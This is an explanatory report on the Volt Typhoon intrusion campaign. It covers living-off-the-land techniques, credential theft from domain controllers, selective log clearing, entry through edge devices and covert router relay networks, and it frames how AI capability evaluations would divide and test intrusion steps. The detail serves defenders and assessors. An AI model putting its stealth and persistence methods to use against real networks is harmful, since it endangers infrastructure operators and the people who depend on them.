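# Living off the land and long pre-positioning in state cyber intrusions: Volt Typhoon and what AI assessments would need to test

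## What are living off the land and pre-positioning, and what is Volt Typhoon?

Living off the land means carrying out an intrusion with tools already present on the victim's systems instead of bringing in malware. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping access to a system in peacetime so that the attacker can disrupt it later. Living off the land helps with pre-positioning because the access is useful only while it stays undetected, and intruders who bring in few tools of their own leave little for defenders to find. The main public case is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States and its closest allies attribute to the Chinese state. It has broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and in some of them US agencies found signs that it had kept its access for at least five years.

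### The basic terms

Every office network comes with tools that administrators routinely use to list machines, open sessions on distant computers, copy files or read logs. CISA (2024), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with American and allied partner agencies, describes living off the land as abusing these native tools to blend in with normal activity. It also saves intruders from having to write custom software. The agencies see it mostly on Windows, because most offices run Windows, but it also works on Linux, on Macs and in the cloud. According to the same guidance, Russian state groups use it as well as Chinese ones, and so do CISA's own red teams (staff who attack a network with permission, to test it).

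Many organisations run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches each computer for suspicious programs and behaviour. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) pointed out that an intruder who uses only built-in tools can avoid the alert that EDR would raise if they introduced a third-party application. CISA adds that EDR may also miss misuse of built-in tools because some vendors assume these tools are safe, and some administrators ask for exemptions so that the software will not block their own work.

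To run these tools, the intruder also needs permission, so they steal valid credentials, such as usernames and passwords or keys, and use them to look like a legitimate user. The best place to find credentials is the domain controller, the server that stores a Windows network's accounts and checks logins. It stores passwords as hashes, which are scrambled versions that cannot be read directly. An intruder who copies the account database can still try to recover the passwords by guessing them on computers outside the network, where the victim cannot see the attempts. If this works, the intruder can log in as nearly anyone in the organisation.

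A power company or waterworks has two kinds of computer system. Its information technology (IT) handles mail, files and billing, while its operational technology (OT) controls physical equipment such as pumps, switches and turbines. An attacker who wants to cut off the water has to affect the OT, but usually gets in through the IT. Edge devices, such as routers, firewalls and VPN gateways for remote workers, sit between the organization's network and the internet. Volt Typhoon typically enters through these devices, and it hides the source of its traffic by relaying it through other people's hijacked routers.

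Dwell time is the time between an intruder's first access and when the intrusion is discovered. It is hard to measure because the evidence of the first access is often gone.

### An intrusion as a sequence of phases

The usual terms for the parts of an intrusion come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK has 15 "tactics", each a goal the intruder is pursuing at some moment. These fall roughly into five stages.

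| Stage | Goals in ATT&CK | In a pre-positioning campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Reconnaissance, resource development | Studying the target and its staff; assembling devices to work through |
| Getting in | Initial access | Often through an edge device |
| Working inside | Execution, privilege escalation, credential access, discovery, lateral movement | Obtaining better accounts and reaching the machines that matter |
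| Staying | Persistence, stealth, defense impairment, command and control | Most of the elapsed time |
| Using the access | Collection, exfiltration, impact | Account data leaves early and sometimes repeatedly; disruption waits |

In real intrusions, operators return to earlier steps in such a table. An operator who loses a password goes back to stealing credentials, and one who finds a new part of the network starts exploring again.

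Assessors of AI systems have a practical reason to divide an intrusion in this way into sub-capabilities, the separately testable abilities it requires. Suppose an intrusion takes eight steps that succeed or fail independently. A system that manages each step 80% of the time completes about 17% of its attempts (0.8 multiplied by itself eight times). A system that manages seven of the steps 99% of the time and the eighth only 18% of the time also completes about 17%. A test that records only whether the system reached the end cannot distinguish the two, but they pose very different risks. If a human partner or an improved version of the system could do the eighth step reliably, the second system would complete more than 90% of its attempts, while making any one step reliable would raise the first system only to about 21%.

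Treating the steps as independent is crude, because a noisy mistake early on can make every later step harder if defenders may now be looking for the intruder. Tests of separate steps therefore cannot replace tests of a whole intrusion, but they are useful for explaining an overall score that would be hard to interpret on its own.

Human operators seem to divide the work along similar lines. MITRE's *Volt Typhoon* (2023), a catalogue entry last revised in July 2026, reports that a separate group, SYLVANITE, breaks in through edge devices and hands the access to Volt Typhoon. If that is right, one team does not always carry out the whole intrusion, even in the standard example of this kind, and an AI system could matter a good deal by taking over one part.

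Stealth fits awkwardly in any such list because it is less a step than a condition on all the other steps. Until recently, ATT&CK put both hiding from defenders' tools and breaking them under one heading, Defense Evasion. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that the April 2026 version split this heading into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The split makes ATT&CK better suited to living off the land, because an AI agent that switches off monitoring software shows a different ability from one that works beside it for a month without setting it off. The second ability is closer to what makes pre-positioning possible, although Volt Typhoon has also done some impairment by selectively clearing logs.

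### Volt Typhoon: disclosure, victims and names

Microsoft (2023) publicly disclosed the group on 24 May 2023, describing it as a state-sponsored actor based in China that had been active since mid-2021 against critical infrastructure in Guam, a US island territory in the western Pacific, and elsewhere in the United States. Microsoft reported victims in the communications, manufacturing, utilities, transportation, construction, maritime, government, information technology and education sectors. It judged with moderate confidence that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. The same day, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which form the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance, issued a joint advisory with technical details for defenders.

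CISA's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a second and much stronger advisory, followed on 7 February 2024. The American agencies confirmed compromises of several organisations' IT networks, mainly in communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater. The victims were inside and outside the continental United States, including in Guam, and some were small organisations with little security of their own that serve larger organisations or important places. The agencies now had high confidence that the purpose was pre-positioning to move from IT to OT. They reported no confirmed victims in the allied countries. The Canadian agency thought the direct threat to Canada was probably lower than the threat to the United States, and the Australian and New Zealand agencies said only that their infrastructure could be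 vulnerable to similar activity.

This advisory also contains the five-year figure, which, counting back from February 2024, puts the start in early 2019, before the usual starting date. Yet Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, a profile for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, still give the timeframe as mid-2021 to the present. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft's evidence began in mid-2021 and that investigators with access to the victims' own machines later found older traces. MITRE's wording, "active since at least 2021", is safer because it allows for an earlier start.

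Volt Typhoon's campaign continued after the disclosures of 2023 and 2024. In October 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reported that the group had used a rapidly changing set of hijacked devices, which researchers call Silent Train, to infiltrate hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. The same month, *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks.

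"Volt Typhoon" is Microsoft's name for the group, replacing the provisional label DEV-0391. Other security companies call it Vanguard Panda (CrowdStrike), Bronze Silhouette (Secureworks), Insidious Taurus (Palo Alto Networks), UNC3236 (Mandiant) and Voltzite (Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems). Other names include Redfly and DazedToad.

These names are not quite synonyms. Each company names a cluster of activity it has seen, mostly in its customers' networks, and then works out how far that cluster matches those of other companies. Malpedia's *Volt Typhoon*, an entry in a reference database on malware and the groups behind it, quotes Secureworks describing Bronze Silhouette as a group that targets US government and defence organisations for intelligence, which is rather different from preparing to sabotage infrastructure such as waterworks. In *Volt Typhoon vs. Flax Typhoon*,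 a comparison with another Chinese group, Zettl-Schabath (2024) observes that companies often write of "overlaps" between groups without making clear whether they mean one group under two names or two groups that cooperate. Companies may use the word simply to avoid committing to an identification. The February 2024 advisory treats the main names as aliases of one group, which is now common practice. Still, a finding about Voltzite or Bronze Silhouette applies to Volt Typhoon only to the extent that the clusters match.

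The identities of Volt Typhoon's members are not publicly known. Zettl-Schabath found no public information on the group's size or structure, and no official link to a particular Chinese agency. She thought a connection to the Strategic Support Force was plausible, but this is inferred from the choice of targets, not from evidence about the operators. The Force was the branch of the Chinese military responsible for space and cyber operations until its reported dissolution in April 2024. China denies the whole account.

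### What the public record rests on

Most of the detailed evidence comes from incident response, in which specialists examine an organisation's machines and logs after a break-in. The February 2024 advisory is based largely on such work by US agencies. Responders can establish which accounts an intruder used, which servers it reached and what it copied. But they can investigate only the organisations that let them in, and can see only the activity that the logs there recorded and kept. CISA's guidance on living off the land says that default logging settings miss much of the relevant activity, and that routers and similar devices can store only a short history. Responders have even less evidence where Volt Typhoon has cleared logs.

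Microsoft's view is broader but less detailed, since its security products run on many customers' computers. It said it went public partly because it could not see other parts of the group's activity and wanted others to look for them.

Network telemetry, which is data about traffic crossing the internet, lets observers see the campaign from outside. Lumen, a large network operator, says its research team Black Lotus Labs can watch mass scanning, the testing of stolen logins, the formation of relay networks and the rapid replacement of control servers, often days or weeks before the same addresses appear in an attack on a particular company. Observers use this data to reach figures like "hundreds of networks", which no incident-response team could reach by investigating one victim at a time. But telemetry can't show what an intruder did after logging in, so a count based on traffic is not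 equivalent to a count of compromises confirmed by forensics, even when headlines use the same word for both.

In December 2023 the US Justice Department, with a court's authorisation, disrupted the KV Botnet, a network of hundreds of hijacked American routers that Volt Typhoon had been using. The FBI and partner agencies say the network consisted mainly of vulnerable Cisco and NetGear models. According to Zettl-Schabath's summary of the court documents, the government tested its method on such routers beforehand and collected no content from them. The court filings are good evidence of what the government did to the routers, but they contain little about the organisations that the group attacked through them. As of August 2024 no one had been indicted, so no defendant had contested the evidence in court.

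Officials' statements are the hardest to weigh, because officials may be drawing on secret intelligence that outsiders cannot check and they also have reasons for speaking. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, linked Volt Typhoon to "the defining threat of our generation". CISA's *U.S. and International Partners Release Advisory Warning of PRC State-Sponsored Cyber Activity* quotes Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency as saying, at the disclosure in May 2023, that the intruder was "leaving no trace behind". That cannot be literally true, because the advisory he was announcing listed traces to search for. Zettl-Schabath suspects that Microsoft and the governments coordinated the timing of their publications to signal to China that they were watching. The officials may still be right, but their remarks are better evidence of how seriously Washington takes the group than of what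 the group has done.

All these sources cover only intrusions that were discovered. CISA reports that when its own red teams use publicly known living-off-the-land techniques, the defenders rarely notice. Those tests involved particular organisations and don't measure how often Volt Typhoon is detected, but they make it hard to believe that the known victims are most of the victims. The known cases are probably not typical either, since they lean towards organisations that kept good logs or received an outside warning, and towards operators who made mistakes. A small utility with no security staff could have had the same intruders in its network for years without appearing in the statistics.

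The gap also affects AI assessment. A test modelled on the published advisories covers only behaviour that investigators caught and reconstructed. An AI system that failed the test might still be able to stay hidden, and even a perfect imitation would only reproduce operations that were eventually discovered.

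## How do the operators work inside a network with so little malware?

Volt Typhoon's operators work mostly by logging in. With an administrator's password, they can do nearly everything they need using the software that administrators use. Microsoft found in 2023 that the group relied almost exclusively on living off the land and on "hands-on-keyboard" activity, in which a person types commands and reads the results instead of leaving the job to a program. The February 2024 advisory, AA24-038A, gives the fullest public account of how these intrusions usually run.

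### The usual pattern, step by step

CISA and its partners divide the typical intrusion into eight steps. They compiled these steps from several confirmed compromises, and the operators adapt their approach to each victim.

The operators first study the organisation from outside to learn how its network is laid out, what security measures it has, how its users normally behave and who runs its systems. They search the web, including the victim's own site, and reportedly use search engines such as Shodan that index devices exposed to the internet. The victim can hardly notice this, since someone reading a public staff page looks like any other visitor. The research helps the operators judge whose accounts are worth stealing and what activity would look odd.

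The operators then break in, typically through a flaw in an edge device. After that, they usually connect through the organisation's VPN, the encrypted link that lets staff work from elsewhere. This makes them look like a remote worker, and the organisation's own encryption protects their session.

An ordinary account gives little control over other people's machines, so the operators look for administrator credentials. They often get them by exploiting a second flaw, in the operating system or a network service, to raise their privileges. This step resembles normal administration less than any other part of the intrusion, but sometimes they can skip it. One organisation had left the credentials of a domain administrator, who controls the whole Windows network, on an unpatched edge device, and the operators took them from there.

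The operators use an administrator's password to move to other machines, mainly through Remote Desktop, a Windows feature that support staff use all day to see and control a distant computer's screen. At one water and wastewater organisation, the operators used the same administrator credentials for the VPN and for Remote Desktop. Over nine months they reached several machines that an administrator might have reason to visit: a file server, a domain controller, a server for managing Oracle software and a vCenter server, which controls an organisation's virtual machines.

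On each machine, the operators use tools built into Windows to work out where they are and what they can reach. CISA lists 20 that they have used to find users, running programs, network connections and other computers. Administrators use the same tools to track down faults, so a single query is weak evidence of an intrusion. The operators also use PowerShell, Windows' scripting tool, to search security logs for particular users and periods.

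They then copy the account database from the domain controller. Windows locks the file while the controller is running, so they use functions that Windows provides for backups or, as Microsoft observed, for setting up new domain controllers. Administrators also back up domain controllers and occasionally add one, but they rarely leave a copy of the account database in a temporary folder. The copying can also leave log entries that CISA tells defenders to look for, so this is probably the easiest of the later steps to spot.

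The operators still have to recover the passwords from their scrambled form. CISA says they probably do this offline, but victims' logs could not confirm it.

Finally, they use the recovered logins to look for a way into the OT. They have tried manufacturers' default passwords for OT equipment, and at some victims the stolen database held credentials for OT systems. At the water organisation they looked through the connections saved in PuTTY, a remote-access program, on the vCenter server. Those connections could have given them access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. At the receiving end, a saved connection looks much the same whether an engineer or an intruder opens it. In one confirmed compromise the operators moved into a control system and could have reached a second.

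The active part of an intrusion can be short. *Chinese Cyberespionage Group BRONZE SILHOUETTE Targets U.S. Government and Defense Organizations* describes three investigations of the group by Secureworks. In the one from June 2021, the operators had the account database within 90 minutes of getting in. After taking credentials, they tend to do little except explore the network further, and they sometimes return over several years to steal newer credentials.

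### Why signatures have nothing to match

Traditional antivirus software recognises malware by its signature, a pattern taken from a known malicious file. The signature may be a fingerprint of the whole file or a distinctive sequence of bytes inside it. This works when attackers use the same program against many victims. It fails when they use a tool built into Windows, because the file is genuine and a signature for it would also match on uncompromised Windows computers.

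Most organisations can't simply remove the tools either. The security company Bitdefender (2025) found PowerShell active on 73% of the computers in its data, though it had expected to find it mainly on administrators' machines. Some of this activity comes from other applications that run PowerShell in the background.

In May 2023 Microsoft published 19 file fingerprints, all for customised copies of one proxy program that the group rarely used. For the rest of the activity, Microsoft offered defenders searches for distinctive commands, and alerts that it warned could also come from unrelated intruders. These searches depend on logs that may not exist. The joint advisory of May 2023, CISA's *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land*, notes that Windows does not by default trace the use of WMI, a built-in management tool that appears repeatedly in Volt Typhoon's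 intrusions.

Stolen logins also let intruders get back in. Intruders have traditionally done this by installing a backdoor, a program that waits for their instructions. A backdoor is usually a file that a scanner might find, and wiping the machine normally removes it. A stolen password leaves nothing on the machine, works anywhere the account is accepted, and still works after the victim has repaired the flaw that let the intruder in. CISA found that Volt Typhoon relies primarily on valid credentials to keep its access, and Microsoft pointed out that passwords cracked from the stolen database would let the operators return if they lost access.

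To evict the operators, the victim therefore has to change passwords. CISA tells any organisation that finds Volt Typhoon to assume that the operators have taken the whole account database, and to reset every account in the domain. The organisation must reset one internal account twice, because Windows also keeps that account's previous password. Stolen passwords are an imperfect backdoor, because users change them and a password alone may not be enough on a system that requires a second proof of identity. In the June 2021 case, Secureworks found that the victim's remote-access system did not require one.

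### Fitting in with one particular network

The built-in tools are all publicly known, and a competent Windows administrator will know most of them. The operators put some of their effort into learning what counts as normal at a particular water company, which no manual covers.

On one domain controller, investigators found that the operators had saved records of successful logins to a file. CISA thinks they wanted to analyse users' login patterns. Such records can reveal which accounts the administrators use, from which machines and at what hours. The operators may have acted on this kind of knowledge. CISA says that in some intrusions they "may have" avoided using stolen credentials outside normal working hours, when a login might have set off an alert. Its caution seems right, because investigators have to infer the habit from an absence of logins.

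The operators have also gone after network administrators' browsing histories and saved passwords. CISA believes they wanted a way into the administrators' personal email and advance warning of network changes that might lock the operators out.

Secureworks saw the operators take similar care in choosing file names and destinations for stolen data. In one case they renamed a Windows tool after the product installed on the server where they were working. In another they disguised the stolen account database as image files. They sent these to a hijacked server at a different organisation in the victim's sector, so the traffic could pass for ordinary business between the two.

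The operators clear some logs and leave others. An empty set of logs would be conspicuous, and clearing even one can leave a record. Administrators so rarely clear the Windows security log that CISA advises defenders to investigate whenever it is cleared. Secureworks observed the operators searching a server for the address of one of their own control servers, apparently to check whether they had left traces.

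Attempts to erase evidence can fail. CrowdStrike's *Business as Usual* describes an intrusion at one customer in which the operators erased the first 12 hours of a day's log on a web server. The gap gave investigators a period to concentrate on. They then discovered that the server software had automatically kept compiled copies of pages the operators had since deleted. The operators had evidently not known that the software did this, or had forgotten.

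### Malware and mistakes

The deleted pages in that case were malware. Several were web shells, pages planted on a web server that run any commands a visitor sends them. The operators had also replaced a component of the server software with a version containing a hidden web shell. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that they reserved this backdoor for especially valuable targets. It said the group had consistently used custom web shells to keep its access in intrusions since mid-2020. Secureworks also concluded, from cases in 2021 and 2022, that the group favoured web shells for keeping access.

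This is hard to reconcile with the government finding that the operators keep their access mostly through stolen logins. The two companies may have seen an earlier period or different kinds of victim, and the clusters of activity they track may not exactly match the agencies'. Both accounts could also be true if the operators keep a web shell on the server they first broke into and rely on credentials everywhere beyond it. In any case, "little malware" describes how they move around inside a network better than it describes how they have always kept access to it.

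The agencies also recorded exceptions. In one compromise, the operators installed Fast Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that opens a channel from inside the victim's network to outside servers, on two machines. They had compressed the files in a way that makes them harder to analyse. CISA also saw them use Mimikatz, a program for extracting Windows credentials. Microsoft saw customised versions of Impacket, a toolkit for manipulating network protocols that can also steal credentials. One domain controller held a file of recorded keystrokes and window titles, which suggests some kind of monitoring software.

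The operators also downloaded an outdated version of a genuine Windows component and ran a free forensic program that copies a computer's memory. Neither is malware, but because the operators brought both in, using them isn't strictly living off the land.

The operators sometimes made mistakes. Microsoft described some of their commands as exploratory or experimental, because they adjusted and repeated them several times. In one of CISA's cases, they tried to copy an administrator's browsing history, failed, and left an error in the log. They then opened an archive that presumably contained the same data, and came back about four months later for the saved passwords. An alert about a rapid run of exploratory commands exposed the intrusion that CrowdStrike investigated. By then a web shell had been on the server for almost six months, but the customer had only recently installed CrowdStrike's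 software.

So an AI system would not have to work perfectly to match these operators. They experiment and leave evidence behind, and many of their victims have not been able to notice it.

### How common this is among criminals

Volt Typhoon stays in networks for an unusually long time, but its limited use of malware is not unusual. Recent figures come from CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), *M-Trends 2026* (2026) from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, and Bitdefender's 2025 study, though each counts something different.

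| Company | Sample | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Its own detections in 2025 | Detections without malware | 82% |
| Bitdefender | 700,000 security incidents on its platform | High-severity incidents in which attackers used built-in tools | 84% |
| Mandiant | Over 500,000 hours of incident investigations in 2025 | Attackers' use of command-line and scripting tools | 45.9% |

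CrowdStrike's share has risen every year from 51% in 2020. It is the strictest of the three measures in one respect, since it counts a detection only if there was no malware. But "malware-free" is broader than living off the land, because it also covers intruders who bring in ordinary software of their own. One of CrowdStrike's examples is a criminal group it calls Chatty Spider, which phoned an employee of an American law firm and talked them into granting access through Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-help program. The group then downloaded a file-transfer program and, when the firewall blocked it, switched to Google Drive. It was trying to transfer files out within about four minutes of getting in.

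Bitdefender's figure is looser, because it counts an attack that ends in ransomware if the attackers used a built-in tool at any stage. A check on separate data from the company's managed detection service gave 85%. Bitdefender also quotes the leader of the ransomware group Black Basta as saying, "We never drop tools on machines." That fits the stages before the ransomware is deployed, but it can't be true of the whole operation, since ransomware is a program that has to run on the victim's machines.

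All three companies sell security products or services and benefit if customers conclude that traditional antivirus is no longer enough. Bitdefender did its research to support a product that restricts built-in tools, and its article promotes that product. The samples also aren't random. CrowdStrike counts its own detections, and one intrusion may produce several. Mandiant sees organisations that had incidents serious enough to call in investigators. None of the percentages therefore measures the share of all intrusions worldwide.

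The general picture is still credible because other details in Mandiant's data support it. In ransomware cases, its investigators saw legitimate and commercially available tools much more often than malware. Beacon, the backdoor component of the Cobalt Strike attack toolkit, appeared in 28% of Mandiant's investigations in 2021 but only 2% in 2025. Attackers still use malware, though, and Mandiant encountered 224 malware families in its 2025 investigations, up from 205 the year before.

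Stolen logins were the way in for only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, while exploited flaws accounted for 32% of the cases where it could identify the route. Intruders who use valid accounts have often broken in first and stolen the credentials afterwards, as Volt Typhoon usually does.

Intruders' use of trusted access seems to have changed little recently. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers the year to June 2026, again lists valid credentials among their main ways in. However, CrowdStrike now counts automated attacks as well as hands-on intrusions, because capable groups now mix the two.

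### What the method reveals about the intruder

Finding built-in tools in an intrusion is weak evidence of who was responsible. If a state group used them in every one of its intrusions, and Bitdefender's 84% were the rate for serious attacks in general, finding them would multiply the odds that this group was responsible by 1/0.84, or about 1.2. An investigator who started with odds of 1 to 99 would end with 1.2 to 99. The exact number depends on a commercial sample, but any method that most attackers share will be similarly weak evidence.

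Living off the land can make attribution harder. Investigators often link intrusions by finding the same malicious code at several victims, but these intrusions may leave no code to compare. CISA says the general lack of conventional technical indicators makes this activity harder to identify and track.

Analysts therefore rely on other evidence. Sophos, which now owns Secureworks, says in its profile *BRONZE SILHOUETTE* that it has moderate confidence that the group works for China, based on how well the victims match Chinese intelligence requirements. The American agencies judged the purpose of the intrusions from the choice of targets and the operators' behaviour, especially their restraint once they have working accounts. A ransomware crew with an entire company's passwords would normally try to make money from them, so waiting for months is much better evidence of a different aim than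 using PowerShell is.

Living off the land requires control of suitable accounts and some skill in system administration, and it often reflects a wish to avoid notice. Secureworks suggests that Chinese groups became more careful after American indictments and public exposure, probably under pressure from their own leadership. That is plausible, but criminals have good reasons to avoid notice too, and Mandiant points out that built-in tools are also convenient.

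Some Chinese state-linked groups do use malware. CrowdStrike's *Unveiling WARP PANDA* describes a China-linked group that broke into American organisations' vCenter systems during 2025 and almost certainly wanted long-term covert access. Its custom malware included a backdoor called Brickstorm and two newly identified implants. Mandiant found a Chinese espionage group installing Brickstorm on appliances that cannot run EDR software, so the malware can remain there beyond the reach of the usual monitoring. An analyst who treated the absence of malware as a sign of a Chinese state group would suspect many ransomware crews and miss these intruders.

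## Why do they come in and hide through routers, firewalls and other edge devices?

Edge devices give the operators both a way in and a place to hide, largely because owners are slow to patch the devices and rarely monitor them.

### The way in

A VPN gateway has to accept connections from anywhere on the internet so that staff can reach it from home, which means anyone can test it for flaws at any hour. It also checks passwords and sometimes stores them, and the computers behind it usually accept the traffic it passes on. An intruder who controls the gateway may therefore already have much of the access they would otherwise need a stolen login to get.

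Few of these appliances can run EDR software, so the owner depends on the device's own short logs. Patching is also awkward, partly because updating a firewall can briefly disconnect everyone behind it. Black Lotus Labs, Lumen's research team, points to a large supply of "end-of-life" models that manufacturers no longer update but owners keep because they still work well enough.

Intruders can therefore achieve a lot with publicly known flaws. In an advisory on other Chinese state groups, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners wrote that the groups were having considerable success with such flaws. At that point, investigators had not seen those groups use a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before the manufacturer has a fix for it. Volt Typhoon does use zero-days, but breaking in through an edge device does not always require one.

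### Relays close to the target

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from nine other countries issued *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* on 23 April 2026. The advisory describes how a covert relay network usually works. The operator connects to an entry node, typically a rented server. The traffic then passes through several hijacked devices and leaves through an exit node, usually in the same region as the target. The victim's logs show only the exit node's address. To trace the traffic one step further back, investigators need data from the exit node or from a network that carried its traffic, and the next address probably belongs to another hijacked router.

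Many organisations block or question logins from abroad, a practice called geofencing. An exit node in the same country, or even the same city, gets round this. Its traffic also blends in, since a company VPN normally receives connections from employees' home broadband. The NCSC suggests that organisations ask whether they would expect connections from consumer broadband addresses, and for many the answer will be yes.

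Black Lotus Labs observed such a chain in July 2022, when a NetGear firewall exchanged a large volume of data over several days with an address at an internet provider in Guam. Further back in the chain, it found two layers of DrayTek routers that seemed to be passing the traffic along. The last relay is not always near the target. From August to November 2023, a hijacked router in Cameroon kept up connections to two servers associated with a European renewable energy firm.

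The owners of the routers, mostly households and small firms, have little chance of noticing the intrusion. The models the operators choose can carry the extra traffic without slowing down, and a small business is unlikely to have anyone who could examine a router. According to the NCSC, Chinese groups use these networks of compromised devices in every phase of an operation, from the first scans to the removal of stolen data, and even for ordinary web browsing when researching a victim.

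None of this depends on the operator's nationality. In July 2026, allied agencies warned that Russian state hackers were also targeting routers.

### The KV-botnet and its removal

A botnet is a set of hijacked devices under common control. Black Lotus Labs named the KV-botnet in December 2023, after tracing its activity back to at least February 2022. The botnet had two main parts. The KV cluster carried hands-on operations against valuable targets and typically had fewer than 100 infected devices in any month. The JDY cluster, which averaged about 800 Cisco routers a month, scanned the internet for possible targets.

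The operators were careful with the KV cluster, opening the server that infected new devices for only about an hour at a time, at irregular intervals, which suggested they were working by hand. Their malware removed security tools and rival malware from the router, then ran only in memory and deleted its own files. This made it hard to find, but restarting the router erased it, so the operators had to keep reinfecting devices.

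So covert relay networks can involve a lot of custom malware even when the intrusions they conceal involve very little. It is uncertain whether Volt Typhoon's own staff wrote or ran this malware. Black Lotus Labs concluded that the group was "at least one user" of the botnet and probably had other covert networks too. The evidence linking the group to the botnet includes the relays into Guam and a drop in the botnet's activity after governments exposed Volt Typhoon in May 2023.

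The FBI began its removal operation in early December 2023, after a judge signed the first warrant on the 6th, and the Justice Department announced it on 31 January 2024. The American Hospital Association's *FBI and DOJ disrupt campaign targeting critical infrastructure* (2024) reports that agents deleted the malware from the routers and blocked their communication with the devices that controlled the botnet. Most of the routers no longer received patches, so deleting the malware did not fix the flaws that had let the operators in.

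The operators noticed and tried to reinfect devices. Black Lotus Labs' follow-up report, *KV-botnet*, describes a burst of activity from 8 to 11 December in which they contacted 3,045 devices. Of these, 2,158 were NetGear ProSAFE firewalls, about a third of all ProSAFE firewalls visible on the internet. About 21% of the 3,045 devices communicated with the operators' server on more than one day, which the researchers took as the rate of successful reinfection. Lumen then blocked traffic to the control servers across its own network, and did the same in January when it found a backup set.

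By the end of January 2024 the researchers could find no new control servers, and they judged the KV cluster dead. The JDY cluster had fallen from about 1,500 devices to about 650. The researchers suspected that the FBI had not targeted JDY, and that its operators had neglected it while trying to save the rest.

### JDY comes back

JDY has recovered since the takedown. Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation*, published in June 2026, counted more than 1,500 devices, most of them in the United States. The company calls this a surge, and the count is more than double the January 2024 low. But "recovery" describes the size better than "expansion", because JDY had roughly as many devices before the takedown.

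JDY once consisted entirely of two Cisco router models, so a manufacturer's patch or a campaign to replace those models could have seriously damaged it. By 2026 it included equipment from Cisco, Ubiquiti, DrayTek, Linksys, the camera maker Hikvision and others.

The JDY malware scans targets but does not break into them. A central server sends each infected device a list of things to look for. The device checks which services an address exposes and which software they run, then sends back the results. Spreading the work over many household addresses makes any one of them less likely to attract attention as a scanner. Most of the addresses JDY scanned belonged to networks of the US military and associated organisations.

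JDY's speed is the main danger to owners of edge devices. Black Lotus Labs saw it increase its scans of Fortinet equipment immediately after a new flaw was disclosed, before most owners could have installed the patch. The researchers infer that Chinese groups quickly use the results to choose targets. They did not trace each scan to a break-in, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise.

### A supplier for several groups

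State hacking groups used to rent or buy their own servers. The NCSC and its partners now believe that most China-linked groups use large networks of hijacked devices that someone else provides, and that several groups may share one network. Chinese security companies run some of these networks. For example, Integrity Technology Group managed Raptor Train, a botnet that the group Flax Typhoon used for espionage.

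*Inside China-nexus cyber espionage infrastructure* (2026), from Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, describes a more elaborate arrangement in which a private "quartermaster", possibly based in Nanjing, equips hackers but doesn't carry out the intrusions itself. Its scanning system, QScan, identifies and profiles targets. The customer receives a preconfigured physical router, QTRouter, and uses it to reach a management system called QTProxy, where they can pick a ready-made route or design one for a particular target. The traffic then travels through an encrypted relay network that Lumen calls Fast Labyrinth.

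Much of Fast Labyrinth consists of commercial proxy services known in Chinese as "airports", which people in China pay for to get round the state's internet censorship. Hackers working for the state can hide their traffic among that of ordinary customers. The Justice Department gives a slightly different account. According to court documents summarised in FOX 13 News' *US shuts down China-linked hacking tools accused of targeting NASA, federal agencies* (2026), the supplier's systems infected internet-connected devices around the world and sent hacking traffic through them. The supplier may well have used both proxy services and infected devices.

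On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI said they had shut down QScan and QTRouter. They called the group behind the systems QTFY and said it was connected to a China-based company whose customers included parts of the Chinese government. Lumen also blocked traffic to the supplier's known addresses.

Black Lotus Labs argues that a supplier like this is a chokepoint, because closing one network weakens every group that uses it. That is probably right in the short term. How long the effect lasts depends on how quickly the customers can find another supplier, and three months is too short to tell. The commercial proxy services have plenty of ordinary customers and can continue without QTFY.

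Sharing also makes attribution harder. If five groups use the same exit nodes, investigators can trace an attack from one of those addresses to the supplier, but they need other evidence to work out which customer was responsible.

### Silent Train

Black Lotus Labs' *Silent Train* (2026) describes a different kind of covert relay network. The researchers first saw it used consistently in November 2023, shortly before the FBI moved against the KV-botnet, and activity increased afterwards. The takedown therefore can't have been the reason for creating the network, though it probably led Volt Typhoon to rely on the network more.

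The operators break into a series of devices when they need them, rather than keeping a stock of infected routers. They connect the devices into a chain, use it against a target and then clean up. Zetter (2026), in *Silent Train*, reports that they use each chain only once and build another if they return to the same target. They often spend only a few hours or minutes inside the victim's network on each visit, and try to erase their traces before they leave.

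Michael Horka, who led the research, told Kapko that the operators could rebuild a chain from different devices in less than two minutes and that their sessions lasted about four hours on average. He said they had exploited more than 27 classes of device in these operations and consistently reserved particular types for particular positions in the chain. Horka compared the result to "an organized inventory of capabilities".

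Nobody can find several vulnerable devices and work out how to break into them in two minutes without preparation, so the operators must know beforehand which devices are available and have a reliable way into each type. Scanning like JDY's could supply a list of suitable devices. This preparation continues all the time, even though the chain is temporary, which matters when estimating the resources such a campaign needs.

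Over three years, Lumen notified hundreds of victims, including telecommunications and satellite companies, defence contractors, government bodies, universities with military ties, and water, energy and transport organisations. DiMolfetta's sources said that Energy Department facilities and utilities were also affected. Targets clustered in Hawaii, California and Texas, which is relevant to what the access was for.

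Most of these findings come from one company, Lumen, which sees only the traffic that crosses its own network. Horka himself warned against treating its observations as a complete census. Lumen also sells security services and promotes one of them in its JDY report. Still, some of the notifications led to investigations inside the victims' networks that uncovered zero-days in named products.

### Why blocklists age, and what takedowns can reach

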